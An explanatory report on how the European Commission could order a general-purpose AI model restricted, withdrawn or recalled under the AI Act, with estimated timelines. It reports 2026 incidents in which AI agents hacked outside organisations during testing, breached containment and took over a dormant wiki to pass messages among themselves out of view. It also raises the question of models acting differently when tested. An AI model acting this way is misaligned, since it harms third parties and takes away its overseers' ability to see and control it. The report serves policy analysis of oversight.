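# How the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and how long it would take

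## The law, the institutions and the models covered

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on AI. Adopted in 2024, it sets rules for companies that supply AI in the 27 member states. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. If one of these models became dangerous while on sale in the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, would have the power to order it off the market. National regulators could ask the Commission to act, but they could not issue an order against the model themselves. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that does not comply.

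The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. On 11 September, after reports that OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had interfered with outside websites, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the remark from the AFP news agency. No such order was publicly known by early December 2026, so any estimate of how long one would take has to rest on the text of the law, the Commission's resources and its speed under other laws.

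### Models, systems and providers

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. An AI system is, roughly, software that operates with some autonomy and works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component of such systems. *Article 3*, a copy of the Act's definitions as amended in 2026 published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of systems or applications. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. ChatGPT is a system because it is an application with an interface, filters and tools around a model. An order against that model could affect all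 the other companies' products that run on it, which an order against ChatGPT would leave running.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission also uses a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ*, one indication is that the model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

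A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for sale or for free. A firm that builds a product on a model, its own or another company's, is a downstream provider. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies wherever a provider is based, so the Act covers American and Chinese developers when they supply models in the EU. In its overview of enforcement, the Future of Life Institute adds that a company which uses its model only inside its own product also places the model on the market once that product goes on sale in the EU. The institute thinks the same could be true of a model sold only outside the EU if another firm builds it into a product for the EU market, but practice has yet to confirm this.

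The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The scope of this exclusion came into question in October 2026. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, which raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Arguably, a test is no longer a laboratory test once the model has entered another organisation's computers. Even so, an order to withdraw a model from the market makes little sense if the model has not been placed on the market.

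### Models with systemic risk

The Act identifies a smaller group of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

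*Article 51*, on the European Commission's site, sets out two ways for a model to enter the category. The model may have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

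To make the first route workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This threshold is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. A data centre performing a billion billion useful operations every second would need about 116 days to reach it. The European Commission wrote in early 2025 that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, though it expected this might change.

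The threshold measures the computation used in training, so it can include models that present no systemic risk and miss models that do. A provider may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk, according to the legal blog article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A model that took less computation to train can still be designated as having systemic risk, which matters as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can also change the threshold to keep up with the technology.

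Providers of these models have extra duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. The notification should save some time in an emergency, since the Commission ought already to know the provider and have basic information about the model. An open-source licence relieves other providers of much of the documentation but does not exempt these providers.

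### Who does what

Article 88, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and references to the Office count as references to the Commission. In practice, the Office's staff would gather the evidence, test the model and talk to the provider, and any order would go out in the Commission's name.

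The staff is small for this task. Days before the powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One amendment entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

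The AI Board consists of one representative per member state. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model, but the Board only advises and coordinates, so member states could not use it to veto an order. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects. It had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. A majority of the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal and reasoned warning about a model. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

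Each country also has market surveillance authorities, regulators that check products on the market and can order companies to change or remove them. These authorities supervise most AI systems but have no enforcement powers over general-purpose models. They may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it. Some governments were slow to set up national supervision. Marcelin noted that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of 27 in March 2026.

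The Digital Omnibus also moved supervision of some AI systems to the AI Office in Brussels. The Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and for systems that form part of EU-designated very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems in products under sectoral safety law, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. ChatGPT running on an OpenAI model would normally come under the AI Office, while a travel company's assistant on the same model would stay with a national authority.

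The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including withdrawal and recall, over the systems it supervises. It must notify the national authority for the market concerned before it orders either. The Commission can therefore take legal action on a product like ChatGPT through the model or through the application.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

In plain words, restricting a model means limiting its supply in the EU, for example to certain customers or uses. Withdrawing it means ending that supply. Recalling it also means taking back or disabling what customers already have.

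Article 93 provides for the withdrawal and recall of "the model", but Article 3 defines these terms only for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to deployers.

Restriction has a clearer legal meaning, although the Act does not define the term itself. Article 93 refers to restricting "the making available on the market", which Article 3 defines, for both models and systems, as supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

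The gap looks like an accident of drafting. Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, a copy of part of the Commission's original proposal for the Act, already has both definitions, and they cover only AI systems. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added later. They also widened the definition of recall, which originally covered only return to the provider, but they did not extend it to models then or in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 3.

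A court would probably apply the definitions to models by analogy, because otherwise two of the three measures would have no clear meaning. No court has ruled on this, and the analogy fits badly in places. Many providers run their models on their own servers and give customers access over the internet. Those customers have nothing to return, and switching off their access would be both a withdrawal and a recall. It is less clear whether a provider that had to withdraw such a model, but not recall it, could keep serving existing customers.

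The word "deployers" also makes it unclear whether recalling a model would require anyone to disable the products that other companies have built on it, or would only require the provider to cut off its own supply. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. This definition excludes private users and may exclude downstream providers, the companies that build products on a model.

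The definitions also describe measures "aiming to" achieve a result. The provider of a model that thousands of people have downloaded could therefore argue that a serious attempt at recall is enough, even if many copies stay in use.

The Commission could avoid much of this trouble by stating in the order exactly what the provider must do, for which versions and customers, and by what date. But careful drafting takes time, and a provider could still contest the unclear terms in court. For a provider's own chatbot, acting through the system has the advantage that the definitions were written for systems.

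### Start dates and sequence of steps

Model providers' obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for models.

The third date is 10 August 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force. It sets the procedure for model evaluations and fine proceedings, and provides for interim measures in urgent cases. It sets no fixed timetable for an ordinary request under Article 93.

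The first known formal use of the new powers came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent information requests to model providers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A case that went all the way could involve the following steps, some of them optional:

1. Detection of the danger
2. Information request
3. Evaluation of the model
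4. Structured dialogue with the provider
5. Hearing of the provider
6. Decision to restrict, withdraw or recall
7. Interim measures, in urgent cases, ahead of a full decision
8. Fines
9. Court review

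## How the Commission learns that a model is dangerous

The Commission can look into a model without a formal report. Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* allows its AI Office to take the actions necessary to monitor providers, so a case could begin with a newspaper article or a phone call. The Office depends on others to notice most dangers. Providers must report serious incidents, and the scientific panel can send alerts. Companies that build on a model can complain, national authorities can ask the Commission to act, and employees can report their employer in confidence. Only providers' reports and the panel's alerts have time limits.

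### Incident reports from providers

Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not set a deadline in days, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

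The deadline for a first report depends on what the incident led to. The law firm BCLP and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* both give some of the Code's deadlines, which are as follows:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
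| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Providers have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because it takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. If critical infrastructure was disrupted, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the Code. The provider must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the timeline, the harm, the model's role and the root cause, among other things (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Providers have one less reason to delay reporting because the Commission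 does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

These deadlines are short enough to be useful in an emergency, but they don't help if the provider hasn't noticed the incident. Signatories of the Code must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users a way to report problems. This makes them less likely to miss an incident.

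A larger gap is that the duty to report applies only after harm has happened. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or damage to critical infrastructure. If a provider's own tests showed that a model on sale could help someone build a biological weapon, the provider would arguably have no incident to report, even though this is the kind of danger that would best justify an emergency order. The Commission would then have to rely on the Model Report, a description of the model's risks and safeguards that signatories submit before release. They must update it when their reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, proposes closing the gap more directly, by requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

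### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 lets the scientific panel send a qualified alert about a model without waiting for harm to occur. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and include a point of contact at the provider.

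*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. A majority of all the panel's members, at least 31 people, must support an alert, however many vote. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. This could save time if the panel's rules allow it for alerts.

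The panel's own work has no time limit. Its members can start preparing an alert whenever they like, but they have other jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. They may also lack evidence. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider, but needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 members). The Office then has two weeks to process the request, and the provider needs more time to answer.

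Once the AI Office has received a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The decision can take longer if the Office asks for more information, because the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. If the Office wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board. A decision to act may lead only to an information request or an evaluation of the model, and any order to withdraw the model would come later.

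The regulation contains no faster procedure for urgent alerts, but the Office can decide on the day an alert arrives, since the two weeks are a maximum. It can also act without an alert. In an emergency, panel members would probably do better to call the Office immediately and vote later.

No qualified alert was publicly known by early December 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none. The panel could still have sent one in confidence, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the Commission must publish.

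### Complaints, national authorities and whistleblowers

Companies that build products on a model may be among the first to notice problems with it. Article 89 gives them the right to complain about a provider, and the Commission published a complaint form on 31 July 2026. The complainant must identify itself, explain the facts and say which obligation it thinks the provider has breached, so showing that a model is dangerous is not enough. The Commission says in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) that it will examine the information it receives, but it has set no deadline for doing so.

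The Commission also has no deadline for answering requests from national market surveillance authorities. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* lists these requests alongside these complaints. An authority that wants the scientific panel's help with its own investigation must apply through the AI Office, which has two weeks to process a complete request. This channel will also work poorly in countries that have been slow to set up their authorities.

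Members of the public can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to complain about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, but not about breaches of model providers' obligations. A user could therefore complain about ChatGPT, but not directly about the model it runs on. The tool's page gives no deadline for a decision.

A provider's employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The tool launched at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), and the Commission promoted it alongside the complaint channels in August 2026. EU protection against retaliation covers reports of AI Act breaches only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law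 Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

An insider is probably the Commission's best chance of learning early about a danger that a provider is hiding, because the provider's own tests would usually reveal it first. Again there is no published time limit, and the AI Office would need to check the insider's claims. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which should help.

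The EU may also find some dangers itself. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026, according to Cornelißen.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. These incidents are the best available evidence of how quickly the Commission learns about a problem.

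On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

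The day after Anthropic's announcement, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained, however, that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

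The two accounts may differ only slightly. The official gave no dates, so the companies may have called the Commission days or only hours before they went public. In the OpenAI case, it is also unclear whether "public" refers to Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July or to OpenAI's on 21 July. If the Commission heard only on the morning of the blog post, Benifei's criticism would be fair in substance even if he had the exact order of events wrong.

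It is also unclear how long the companies had known. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July, and Anthropic by 30 July. If OpenAI worked out its models' role only after Hugging Face's disclosure, it would have met the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches by reporting to the AI Office before its own announcement. If OpenAI had noticed the attack while it was happening, the deadline could have passed before the announcement. In either case, the duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not yet have ordered anything.

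Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches in that definition, but the guidelines are not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel, considered this incident reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), but warned that future ones may not be. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that are being tested (MLex, 2026).

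OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient. It sent information requests to a wider group of providers in August and later opened an investigation. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. The panel had only begun work that summer, so it may be quicker next time, but 80 days is too slow for an emergency response.

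Two other incidents took much longer to be disclosed, more than three months in each case. In May, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it only on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks, TNW reported. On 11 September, researchers published findings that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May.

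OpenAI probably did not formally report either incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier on the wiki case and adds that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which TNW took to be about the wiki. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later in September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but neither of the other two incidents. Euractiv's version is probably right, since it treats the three incidents separately and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident.

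Google has also been slow to disclose an incident. According to Fischer and Presta, it waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a government portal for health statistics, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting. If it works, the Commission might hear of a similar incident within days, but only after someone at the company has noticed it.

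## Information requests and model evaluations

If the Commission suspects that a model is dangerous, it can gather evidence by questioning the provider under Article 91 of the AI Act and testing the model under Article 92. The Act does not require either step before a model is withdrawn, but an order would be hard to defend in court without good evidence. Neither article sets a time limit in days, so the Commission could move quickly, though its first cases have taken months.

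### Information requests

*Article 91*, on the European Commission's site, allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires it to keep, such as records of how it trained and tested the model, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

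The Commission chooses the deadline, and the Act gives no minimum. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, it must weigh the interests of those concerned, including their right to be heard, against the need to keep the investigation moving. If people were in danger, the Commission could probably defend a deadline of a day or two for answering a few specific questions, but probably not for handing over years of test records. A provider can request an extension before the deadline passes, but it must give reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the extension would harm the investigation.

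Some of the regulation's minor rules could also cause delays. Deadlines start running on the next working day, so if a request arrives on a Friday, the time to answer it is counted from Monday. Providers must normally answer digitally, with a qualified electronic signature (the kind that EU law treats like a handwritten one), and an answer counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it. These delays matter little in an investigation lasting months, but losing a weekend might matter in an emergency.

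Providers can be fined up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading answers or failing to answer. In practice, a company that doesn't answer seems to risk a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in August 2026.

Mätzler gives the title of the first requests as "Simple request for information", which fits this account. In EU competition law, a company can be fined for ignoring a formal decision but not for ignoring a "simple request". But the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so the Commission could arguably skip the second request in an emergency. If it didn't, an uncooperative provider could delay the process by another deadline by staying silent.

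### The requests of August and October 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It asked how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55.

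The number of companies that received the safety questions is unclear. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. In October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) gave the same figure for copyright and safety requests combined. In the interview behind that article, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. She had told Euractiv that some providers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been talking to them closely for months.

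The Commission does not appear to have published the deadlines for replies to these requests.

A second round of information requests in October dealt with the July incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel contributed questions after its special meeting on 9 October, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives the main ones. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked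 about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

By early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Euronews described the case as an investigation, although the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that these could open in December or January. The Commission needs formal proceedings only to impose fines, and the procedural regulation allows it to use its other powers, including evaluations and requests to withdraw a model, before opening them.

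On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still reading answers. It would probably need less time in an emergency. It had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days, and the attacks were already over, so a few more weeks did not obviously put anyone at risk. The companies took less than eight weeks to answer the second round of requests, which went out after 9 October and had been answered by 4 December. Even so, two rounds of written questions at this pace would take far too long in an emergency.

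Another weakness of written answers is that they come from the company under suspicion. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, for example on computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market.

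### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

*Article 92*, on the European Commission's site, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel

The Commission would normally have to wait until the provider had answered an information request, or had failed to, before evaluating compliance. It can investigate systemic risks without first making a request, so this is the better choice in an emergency, but the option is available only for models with systemic risk. If a dangerous model were not yet in that category, the Commission would first have to designate it or send an information request.

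Whichever reason it gives, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Act doesn't say how, or how long member states should have to respond. Article 92 doesn't mention a meeting, so the Office could presumably write to the 27 representatives and give them a day or two to comment. If it waited for a regular Board meeting instead, the delay could be serious. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and, according to Uuk, expected to meet again in early March 2027, about 15 weeks later.

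The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, to discuss the provider's own tests, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risks. This could save time if the provider has already studied the problem and is willing to share its results. The Office doesn't have to hold a dialogue, so a provider can't delay an evaluation by insisting on one.

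### What access includes

To get access, the Commission sends the provider a request that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a time limit, and mentions the fines for refusing. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, this request is a decision, which must also specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The decision may set minimum connection speeds, so a provider could not comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

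The access can include:

- an application programming interface (API), through which the testers' software sends queries to the model
- the source code
- the model's weights, which are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- internal access, including everything the provider's own employees can use

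The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the provider could see which dangers the Office was testing for and adjust the model to pass those tests.

The provider must give access "without undue delay" and within a time limit that the Commission again sets itself. How short that limit could reasonably be depends on the kind of access. A company that sells a model through an API could open an account for the Office within hours, although removing the usual safety filters might take longer. Providing copies of the weights would take more time, because the Office would need powerful computers to run the model and strong security to prevent its theft. Testing on the provider's infrastructure would avoid moving the weights, but the testers would have to trust the provider's equipment.

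The Office could often test a model without waiting for a decision. It could buy ordinary access to a model that is on sale, or download one whose weights are public, and start testing the same day. This would arguably be part of its general monitoring, for which the Act does not require it to consult the Board. With ordinary access, the provider's filters could hide what the model can do, and the provider could see the queries. Such access might still be enough to test for a danger that any customer could run into.

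### Who would do the testing

The AI Office can test a model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The procedural regulation provides three ways to appoint them, which differ a good deal in speed:

| Route | Likely speed |
| --- | --- |
| Public call for experts, who can then go on a standing list | Slow for a new call, but quick if the list already exists |
| Direct appointment of scientific panel members | Quick, because it needs no call |
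| Procurement under the EU's financial rules | Usually slow |

The standing list is a good idea because the Commission can pick experts from it without a further selection procedure. But the list has to exist before an emergency, and the Commission does not appear to have published one. Until it does, the quickest choice is the panel, whose members the Commission has already vetted for expertise and independence, though some may not be free at short notice.

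For every appointment, the Commission must also consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must assess the expert's information security too. These checks could cause problems for specialist testing firms, many of which work for the companies that build the models. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but the provider may submit reasoned objections to an appointment and could cite the contract. The regulation doesn't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers any objections.

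In late 2026, the AI Office was still working out what it expects from outside testers. It had already published a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. On 27 November, the Commission's *Call for participants* announced another workshop, to be held in January 2027, on "embedded" evaluations, in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The workshop's questions include who should qualify, what the experts should see and how long they should stay. Embedded experts might notice a danger early, but a method that requires a long stay is not much use once an emergency has begun.

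### The talks over access to Mythos

The EU's attempts to access Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 show how long access can take without a legal power to demand it. Anthropic unveiled the model in April and let only selected organisations test it, through Project Glasswing. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on.

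On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not given the Commission access to Mythos (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cyber model that month. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

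At the end of May, Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to ask for access in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The meeting seems to have worked, since within days Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

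Anthropic had offered access, but ENISA could not yet use the model. Regnier welcomed only "potential future access", according to Foo. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* adds that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. A further complication came on 12 June, when access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was suspended on national security grounds, according to a note by the French AI and Digital Council.

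In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled in the preceding months to get access to some leading models, including Mythos. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, about five months after Anthropic unveiled the first version of Mythos.

A formal request should now be much faster, because a provider that refuses risks a fine. Until August the Commission could only ask, and Anthropic had not put the model on general sale. But the legal power removes only part of the delay. In June, the EU still lacked access after Anthropic had agreed in principle, because neither side had the security arrangements in place. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, and having it ready would help a great deal in an emergency. The suspension in June also suggests that events outside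 the EU could interrupt access, even if the provider is willing to cooperate.

### Staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. If they were divided evenly among the four kinds of systemic risk that the Commission gives as examples, nine people would cover each kind for every provider of the most capable models. Few of them could work on an emergency without neglecting other work.

Politicians and officials were worried about this before the powers began. The Next Web reported that five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May to say that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. According to LaCasse, Politico had reported in April that officials inside the Office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority within the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. The lack of authority may matter more for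 an emergency order, because the Office's staff can work through a weekend but the Commission has to adopt the decision.

The position has since improved. The 38 people the Office was adding would roughly double the staff working on these models, but it is unclear how many will test models, and new staff need time to learn the job. The Office's lead scientific adviser also supports testing and evaluation. ENISA's experience with two of the leading models could help in a case about cyberattacks, but would be less useful in one about biological danger.

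A larger staff would help more with ordinary supervision than with a single emergency. In an emergency, the Office mainly needs a few people who know the model and the type of danger and have working access to the model. It would be much better placed if it had already tested the provider's earlier models.

### How long an evaluation would take

No evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026, and the Commission has not said how long one should take, so the estimates below are rough. They assume that the provider cooperates, that the model is already on sale, and that the Office wants to check for one specific danger, such as the model giving working instructions for a certain type of attack.

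| Step | Legal time limit | Estimate for an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting the AI Board | None | 1 to 3 days |
| Requesting and receiving access | Set by the Commission | 2 to 7 days |
| Appointing panel members as experts, if needed | None | 1 to 5 days, while waiting for access |
| Testing and writing up the results | None | 3 to 10 days |

This adds up to between 6 and 20 days. Testing could be at the short end of its range if outside researchers or the provider had already found a way to trigger the dangerous behaviour, because the Office would only have to reproduce it. It would take longer if the Office had to build new tests or needed specialists to check whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory.

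A broad evaluation would take much longer, probably a few months. To find out whether a model might evade human control, for example, testers would need to observe it in many situations and make sure it doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Either kind of evaluation could take weeks longer if the provider disputed the access decision or supplied access that didn't work properly.

In an emergency, the Commission would probably take several of these steps at once. It could send a short list of questions on the first day, consult the Board by email, and start testing the model through an ordinary account while its lawyers drafted the access decision. If the provider's answers confirmed the danger, the Commission could rely on them and do the full evaluation later.

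## The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

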